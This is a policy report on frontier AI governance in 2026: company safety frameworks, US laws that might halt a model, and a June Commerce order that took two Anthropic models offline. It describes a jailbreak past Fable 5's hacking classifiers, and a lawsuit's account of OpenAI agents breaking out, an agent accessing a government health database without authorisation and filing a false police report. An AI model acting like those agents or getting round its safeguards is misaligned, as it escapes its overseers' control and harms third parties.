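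OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is worded more firmly, but the company's leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risk and has the final say overall. The board can reverse leadership's decisions. The promise got its first serious test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and that it was pausing work and slowing the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and described the safeguards it would need for release.

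So the threshold did affect what OpenAI did. The company slowed down before it was sure, and the extra monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But as the title indicates, OpenAI was rewriting its framework in the same month that its own model approached the framework's highest level. A rewrite might well improve the rules, since the company had just learned a lot about how they worked, but it also meant that OpenAI was setting the standard by which it was being judged.

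Google DeepMind commits itself to less than either. Stelling and colleagues gave it no more than 25 percent on halting and found version 3.0 of its framework vaguer than version 2.0. The new version refers to an "appropriate governance function" instead of naming the internal councils that would review a model. It also lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that of models competitors have already released. OpenAI has a similar clause. If several companies reason this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and the total risk can keep rising even though no single company adds much. The industry argues that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage. That is true, but it is a reason to bind all of them at once, which the Seoul commitments were meant to do.

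### Could anyone enforce the promises?

The Seoul commitments are not a contract or a treaty, and no court could order a company to follow them just because it signed them. Other laws might give them some indirect force.

American consumer-protection law forbids companies from deceiving their customers, and regulators have used it against firms that broke their own published privacy policies. If Marlow advertised that it never releases a model above its threshold and then knowingly released one, a regulator could argue that it deceived the people who chose it for its caution. The regulator would have to show that the promise was definite enough to be false and that it mattered to customers. "We may pause" would probably be too vague. It would also be hard to accuse a company of deception if it openly changed its policy before acting, as Anthropic did. Another limit is that the people most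 at risk from a catastrophe may never have been customers.

A law can bind companies more directly by requiring them to follow their own frameworks. California's SB 53 does this, and developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that also calls for a framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. Such a law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a vague commitment is hard to violate. Companies can also separate their ambitions from their legal obligations. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so its promises to delay may not be enforceable under SB 53.

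### Do the promises change what companies do?

Most supporters in 2024 did not claim the promises would be enough. Bengio said regulation would have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected them to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for national laws. By that standard, the promises have had some success. Twelve companies wrote down what they would do, which let reviewers compare the companies and notice when they backed away from their commitments. Lawmakers in California and Europe also had an existing practice to build on.

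The promises have a much weaker record as a way to stop a dangerous model. Eight signatories didn't produce the promised document, and the company with the most explicit promise to pause withdrew it when keeping it began to look disadvantageous. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

Companies sometimes hold models back without a formal promise to do so. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve its protections against hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that he could extend the delay if "we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Anthropic's shares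 rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is weak evidence against the idea that investors will punish any company that waits, since it comes from one day's trading and a short delay. Amodei might have decided not to wait, and no outsider could have made him. Alongside the delay, Anthropic called for federal pauses in AI training.

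## Which existing laws could the US government use to halt a model?

No existing US statute gives officials a general power to halt a dangerous AI model, so a president who wanted to stop one would have to adapt a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a Biden-era memo, reviews eleven groups of such laws and concludes that together they do not create a licensing system. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise argues that Congress would have to give some agency the authority to license models, because none has it now.

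Export-control law is the only law known to have been used to take frontier models offline. The Commerce Department used it against Anthropic in June 2026. Other existing laws are a worse fit, but the government may try them if it wants to act quickly.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get what it needed from private industry. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, make companies accept such orders, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Title III lets the government offer companies money to expand production, and Title VII lets it demand information.

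The trigger for Title I is broad. The president must consider the action necessary or appropriate to promote "the national defense", a phrase that Congress widened after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to include protecting critical infrastructure (Mehra, 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*). Action against a model that could break into the power grid might well qualify. But the president must also find that the material in question is scarce and essential to defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The scarcity requirement fits a shutdown poorly, because the government's concern would be that too many people could use the model.

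The bigger difficulty is that the Act lets the president order a company to do certain work first, but not to stop its other work. If the government wanted to delay the new model that Marlow is training, it could place a priority order with Marlow's cloud company for all the computing power that the training needs. Marlow would then have to wait until the cloud company had served the government. But the government would need a real defence job for those servers and would have to pay for it. Marlow could look for servers elsewhere in the meantime, and could resume training when the job ended. To take the current model offline as well, the government would also have to fill the machines that serve Marlow's forty million users with defence work.

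The power to allocate goes further, because the Act lets the president allocate on whatever conditions, and to whatever extent, he thinks necessary. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could in theory reserve scarce chips for developers that meet safety conditions, or order other developers to put different work ahead of dangerous models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thinks the breadth of the power would arguably favour the government in a dispute over the terms on which a company supplies an existing model. A government lawyer could try to stretch the power to cover a shutdown by arguing that it includes allocating nothing.

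Mehra objects that the Act exists to make essential goods available, whereas regulating AI does something else. Mehra was criticising President Biden's use of the Act in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training, security and test results, which is a milder measure than a shutdown. The Institute for Law & AI found it legally dubious to argue against that reporting requirement on the grounds that the Act is about production and not restriction. The argument is much stronger against a shutdown, because the government would not be trying to obtain anything.

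Past use of the Act mostly supports Mehra. A partial exception came in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. The government can therefore use the Act to block a transaction, though the agency did so to keep the supplies for Americans. In the same month President Trump invoked the Act to keep meat-processing plants open, which is the opposite of a shutdown. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

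A company that received a shutdown order under Title I could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when officials claim vast power from an ambiguous statute. But disobeying the order while the courts decide would risk criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects a company would comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days.

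The government could not use the Act to seize the servers either. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. No president is known to have used the Act to halt an AI model. When the defense secretary threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026, the aim was to get the company's model with fewer restrictions.

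The Act may soon lapse. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it to 11 December in a stopgap spending law, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The president signed the law on 2 September, GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports. The administration has continued to use the Act since then. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries.

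Unless Congress extends the Defense Production Act again, the government will lose the power to place new priority orders after 11 December, as it did for some weeks in late 2025. Existing contracts would continue. A House bill, which a committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April, would renew the Act until 2031 but allow the president to use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. If the bill becomes law, a president who wanted to try Title I against an AI model would first have to declare an emergency.

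### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

Presidents mostly use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law, to impose sanctions. To invoke it, the president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and may then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or foreign national.

The president might use IEEPA to forbid Marlow from selling access in a particular country, or to require a safety test before any foreign sale. The law would not let the president stop Marlow from serving a domestic customer, such as a dentist in Ohio. It is also poorly suited to domestic dangers, such as a model built in California escaping from a test there.

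This limit may be weaker in practice. An IEEPA ban on serving foreigners could cut off Americans too, as the export-control order did in June 2026, if the company could not tell its users apart. A judge might then ask whether the president was using a power over foreign trade to regulate a domestic product.

IEEPA also excludes personal communications and "informational materials", an exception Congress wrote to protect the exchange of ideas across borders. This exception helped block a ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in 2020. President Trump invoked IEEPA against the app that August, and the Commerce Department drew up a ban on new downloads. A federal judge in Washington blocked that ban in September, hours before it was due to take effect, and the remaining restrictions in December. The judge found that the government had probably exceeded its powers, partly because people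 use TikTok to share films, photographs and messages. Congress passed a law aimed specifically at TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

It is unclear whether the exception protects an AI model in the same way. A model's answers look like information, but its weights are a file that no human can read, and the Institute for Law & AI considers it uncertain whether IEEPA covers the transfer of weights overseas. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, raised the exception when it sued over the June order. Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, which had featured in the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down the administration's IEEPA tariffs. After that decision, a president would find it harder to persuade a court that IEEPA's general wording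 includes a power to shut down AI models.

The government came closest to using IEEPA on frontier AI in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report transactions that could help those customers train powerful models for hacking. The rule would have helped officials find a foreign developer's training run, but it did not itself order anyone to stop.

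Separate Commerce Department rules, based largely on IEEPA and a 2019 executive order, cover technology from countries the department classes as foreign adversaries, such as China and Russia. The department can ban a transaction or attach conditions to it if the technology was designed, made or supplied by a company that such a country owns, controls or can direct, and if the department finds that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. It normally gives the company 30 days to answer a provisional decision, so the process is not designed for an emergency that unfolds in hours.

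In June 2024 the department used these rules against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in the United States in July and stop sending updates there at the end of September. Americans who had already installed the software could legally keep using it. A ban on a Chinese AI model might work similarly. The department could try to stop the developer from offering its chatbot in the United States, and perhaps stop American cloud companies from dealing with it, but copies that people had already downloaded would still run. The rules don't apply to an American developer whose model and technology are American, so the department couldn't use them against most of the models that have prompted calls for a shutdown power.

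### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a shutdown power, because parts of it let the president close communications facilities. The government used an older form of this power over radio in the First World War, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Different parts of the section apply under different conditions.

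During a war, the first part lets the president give some communications "preference or priority" over others, according to GBH's *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential control* (2025). Like a priority order under the Defense Production Act, this power puts some traffic first but does not stop the rest. The law does not define the "continuance of a war", so it is unclear when the power would begin or end.

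Another part applies once the president proclaims a war or a national emergency. It covers radio stations and devices that give off electromagnetic radiation and could help someone navigate from more than five miles away. Congress added the wording about navigation in 1951 because it feared that enemy bombers would follow American radio signals to their targets. The Institute for Law & AI considers it arguable that the wording includes data centres, since computers also give off radiation. But a lawyer would have to explain how servers could help someone navigate, and the institute considers the use of this power against AI unlikely.

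A third part covers wire communication. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war, the government may take over or close "any or all facilities or stations for wire communications", according to Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies*. Some people have read this as an internet kill switch, and a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to amend it.

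The wire provision fits a data centre better than the radio provision does. If a court counted only the cables as a communications facility, the president could disconnect Marlow's customers, but Marlow could keep running the model inside the building. If the whole data centre counted, the president could close it, which would also shut down the systems of the banks, shops and hospitals that rented space there. Either way, the president would first have to proclaim a war or the threat of one, and an accident at an American company would not obviously qualify.

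In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) discuss compulsory government review of models before release, a lesser measure than a shutdown. They reject both IEEPA and the Communications Act as legal grounds for such review because courts would probably reject such stretched readings. A shutdown order would stretch the Communications Act even further, and no president is known to have used section 706 against an AI system.

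### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, has made companies destroy AI models. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. When a company has built a model with data it obtained wrongly, the FTC may demand that it delete the model as well as the data, because the company would otherwise keep most of what it gained by breaking the law.

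The FTC's order against the photo app Everalbum became final about four years after the company introduced face recognition in 2017. The FTC announced a settlement in January 2021 and finalized it that May. The order gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the affected models.

In March 2022 the FTC announced a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app for children called Kurbo. The government alleged that the company had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms built with it.

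Both companies settled, so neither case tested how a court would treat a deletion order that a large developer fully litigated. A frontier developer would have far more reason to fight an order, because its model might have cost billions of dollars to train and an order about a small part of the data could force it to delete the entire model, since removing the influence of particular data from finished weights is difficult.

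Deletion orders also serve a different purpose from emergency orders. Everalbum's models were unlawful because of where the data came from, even if they had never hurt anyone. A dangerous model may have been trained on lawful data. In an emergency, officials would normally want the company to stop running the model at once but keep the weights.

The FTC might still have a broader role. The Institute for Law & AI argues that courts could treat releasing a model without proper safety measures as an unfair practice, since the law covers likely harm as well as harm that has already happened. The FTC can also ask a federal judge for a temporary injunction during a case, which is much faster than waiting for a final order. But it would need evidence that a company violated consumer law, and the same memo reports the view that this law is an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development.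 The FTC has little experience with those risks. Its deletion orders are useful precedents for what a government can demand at the end of a case, but they don't give the FTC the power to shut down a model in an emergency.

### Asking a judge to stop development

Private groups can try to halt a model without waiting for the government. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to block further development of the most advanced models.

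The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July breakout of OpenAI's agents, which it says the company discovered only days later. It also lists other incidents, including an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits argue that some of the companies' practices are unlawful in themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), these include letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

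California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets a judge issue an injunction ordering a company to stop them. Its breadth appeals to the nonprofits because it lets them ask for a halt even though no statute mentions halting AI. Unlike the Seoul promises, an injunction would also be legally binding, and a company that disobeyed it could be held in contempt of court.

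The nonprofits face at least two obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, and a group worried about a future catastrophe may not have lost anything yet. The California Supreme Court eased this requirement in 2023 by ruling that an organisation could count staff time it had diverted to responding to the practice. The nonprofits may have that kind of loss, but they would still have to link it to the conduct they want to stop. The state attorney general could sue under the same law without showing any loss.

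The second obstacle is the size of the request. California judges may decline to grant an injunction under this law if doing so would require them to settle complex economic policy or do the work of a regulator. A freeze on frontier AI would require someone to decide which models are too advanced, which research can continue and when the freeze should end, and to check that five companies comply. The companies will probably argue that this is a job for legislators. The nonprofits can answer that legislators have not done it and that judges often stop dangerous conduct. That answer would be more persuasive for a narrow injunction, such as one against a particular kind of test with internet access, than for a halt to the whole field.

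Even if the nonprofits won completely, the ruling would bind only the companies in the case, and other developers, including those in China, could continue. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled. The nonprofits could ask for a preliminary injunction, which might come within weeks, but they would have to persuade the judge that they were likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than stopping.

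### An order or a request?

A government can also ask a developer to pause work rather than order it to. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency responsible for electronic intelligence and for protecting secret government systems, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had each found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects data on the internet.

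In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had told the government about the weaknesses first, had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. If the newspaper's report is right, the companies may have done part of what the agency wanted, but the statement does not show that they agreed to the rest.

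They were legally free to refuse. The NSA has no general power to tell private companies what mathematics to study, and a request creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. Officials do not have to declare an emergency, make a finding or publish their reasons before they ask. A company that agrees to a request usually has no order to challenge in court, and its customers may never learn why a product disappeared.

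A request can still have considerable force if an order might follow. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, by the government's account of the June dispute, officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw its model and issued the export-control order after the company refused. Baker made a similar point about the Defense Production Act, observing that the government can get results through consultation simply because the power is available. In 2024, however, the Supreme Court held in a case about the National Rifle Association that officials may not threaten legal action to coerce private companies into suppressing someone's speech. A company might invoke that decision if officials threatened it over publishing research, though it would have to show that they had moved from persuasion to coercion.

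The government also has influence as a customer. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a president could probably require federal contractors to follow AI safety rules, and suggests these rules could forbid releasing a model before a safety review. But courts have blocked some ambitious conditions of this kind. The Center for American Progress' *The White House* notes that challengers won injunctions against Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors' staff. A developer could also avoid the conditions by giving up its federal contracts.

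When the government wants several companies to pause together, they may fear that an agreement between competitors would break antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to approve voluntary agreements that support national defence, and gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under those agreements. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that such an agreement could include a pause in training or a limit on how fast training runs grow. Section 708 does not expire with Title I on 11 December, so the government could still use it after that date. But each company must consent, and a company that thought its competitors were about to overtake it could refuse.

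### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | What it allows | Main obstacle to a shutdown | Known use to halt a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | President considers it necessary for national defence | Putting government orders first; allocating materials, services and facilities | Congress designed it to obtain goods, not stop them; expires 11 December 2026 unless renewed | None |
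| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Blocking transactions with a foreign element | Does not cover purely domestic use; exempts informational materials | None |
| Commerce rules on foreign technology | Undue risk from technology linked to a foreign adversary | Banning a transaction or attaching conditions | Does not reach a purely American model | None |
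| Communications Act, section 706 | War, threat of war or national emergency, depending on the part used | Giving some traffic priority; closing or taking over communications facilities | Unclear whether it covers AI data centres; could cut off unrelated services | None |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Unfair or deceptive business practice | Seeking an injunction, or deletion of a model | Needs a consumer-law violation; final orders can take years | None; deletion orders concerned smaller models |
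| California Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Asking a judge for an injunction | Private plaintiffs must show a loss; a judge may leave the issue to legislators | Suit pending since 12 November 2026 |
| Informal request | None | Asking a company to pause | The company may refuse | NSA reportedly asked for a research pause; the companies announced none |

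## What happened when a US order took two models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By that night the company had withdrawn both models for all users, including Americans. The controls lasted eighteen days.

### From the launch to the letter

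Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted partners use the model to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

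Anthropic was already on bad terms with the government. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in military work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also describes a dispute over access to an earlier Mythos model. After the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more, and officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan cite, reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

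The warning that led to the order came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards, and the company told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. By Friday morning at least five other companies had also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

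Officials spent part of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

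Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The term included Anthropic's foreign employees.

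The letter restricted who could access two models. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, and Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. By contrast, a full shutdown under SB 1047 would have included training and internal use.

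The restriction became a worldwide shutdown because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The rule depended on a person's legal status, not their location, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. If Marlow received the same letter, it could block users in Canada, but a Canadian nurse in one of its customer's American hospitals would look like any other member of staff. Marlow's contract is with the hospital chain, so it may not know she exists, and a US address or bank card would not prove she was a citizen.

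Anthropic might in time have built identity checks and reopened the models to Americans only, though it may not have wanted to. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that switching off access may also have served a political purpose, since a shutdown that affects everyone puts more pressure on the government than one that affects only foreigners. But on the first evening Anthropic had little choice but to shut the models off for everyone, because it had only a few hours to comply and faced criminal penalties for getting it wrong.

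### How the controls ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. By 16 June the talks had stalled and the controls were still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan.

Lutnick first eased the order in a second letter on 26 June, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered roughly 100 institutions, according to *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026). Fable 5 remained restricted (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could vet 100 organisations but not the general public, who used Fable 5. Listing organisations also solved the nationality problem, because Anthropic now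 had to check only whether a customer was on the list.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available to the public worldwide again on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic had made one technical change in the meantime, training a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports, from the text of Lutnick's letter, that Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic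 broke its commitments.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these things persuaded the department, and there may have been another reason. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that on the day of the order, an official told reporters the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. If that was the real condition, the classifier may have mattered less than the time that had passed.

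### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's account that weekend, writing that a trusted partner of both sides had shown a way round Fable 5's guardrails, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Sacks described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries like China and Russia could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026), a Reuters report.

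Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the same jailbreak as narrow. The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, without specific details of the security concern. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic also said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

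By the end of June, Anthropic had tested the claim more fully. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic says that it sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that a minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within that margin.

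Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

The published evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious this jailbreak was, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The government has published no technical evidence. But its concern may not have depended on what the Amazon researchers got out of the model. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who learned of a minor jailbreak two days after the launch could reasonably wonder whether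 a more serious one would follow.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. Anthropic says officials demanded a withdrawal within 90 minutes without explaining the threat. A government source complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when the company could have fixed it or paused access. Both accounts may be true if Anthropic saw nothing serious enough to justify a withdrawal. The new classifier shows that this jailbreak could be fixed in two weeks, though perhaps not in an afternoon.

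### The legal mechanism

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main law behind Commerce Department controls on "dual-use" items, which are civilian products and knowledge that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods.

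The rules also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, this counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". If Marlow needed a licence to send a chip design to India, it would also need one to show the design to an Indian engineer in its Texas office.

BIS can control an item by writing a public rule or by privately notifying one company, in an is-informed letter, that a stated export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and that they often come before a wider public rule. No earlier letter had applied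 to every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the 2018 Act, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, a section of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

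The second provision is a poor fit for a worldwide order. It might justify keeping Fable 5 from a company in Shanghai that works for the Chinese army, but it is harder to see why it would apply to a dentist in Denmark. The department could answer that accounts are easy to share or steal, so Russians might end up using a Danish account. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain in his letter which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

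### Is using a model remotely an export?

Someone in Denmark who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's system and gets an answer back, but never receives the model's weights. The department's case depended on treating this exchange as an export, and the main unsettled legal question is whether it can do so.

Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, separates three things that the government might have been controlling. The weights are the easiest to call technology. But a control on the weights alone would affect not ordinary users but Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might need to repair the flaw. (The letter of 26 June exempted these employees for Mythos 5.)

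A second possibility is that the models' answers are the export. The regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled, so an answer that helped someone build such software might count. The Harvard essay argues that Lutnick's letter named the models but no kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help to make. Most of the answers also did not exist yet, and BIS has previously said that potential access to technology is not a release of it.

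The remaining issue is access itself, which the letter restricted. Past practice weakens the department's case. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, as long as the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

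The department's best answer may be distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of this. If access lets a foreign company copy much of what the model can do, giving access begins to look like handing over the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it, slowly and with difficulty. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation arguably shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release.

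This comparison is good but not decisive, because distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code, and the rule on object code concerns foreigners inside the United States, not people abroad. Rozenshtein called the legal basis "plausible" before the letter's text was public. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". The published text strengthened the sceptics' case because it confirmed that the department had relied on provisions about military intelligence to restrict everybody.

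Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but on 23 June its customer Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working in Canada. The court was unlikely to rule quickly. The 2018 Act exempts decisions under it from the statute that normally lets courts review what agencies do, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of the reason for a judge to decide the question.

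### Due process and free speech

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had been able to see the evidence and fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the controls. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that they read the 2018 Act as requiring before the department identifies an emerging technology.

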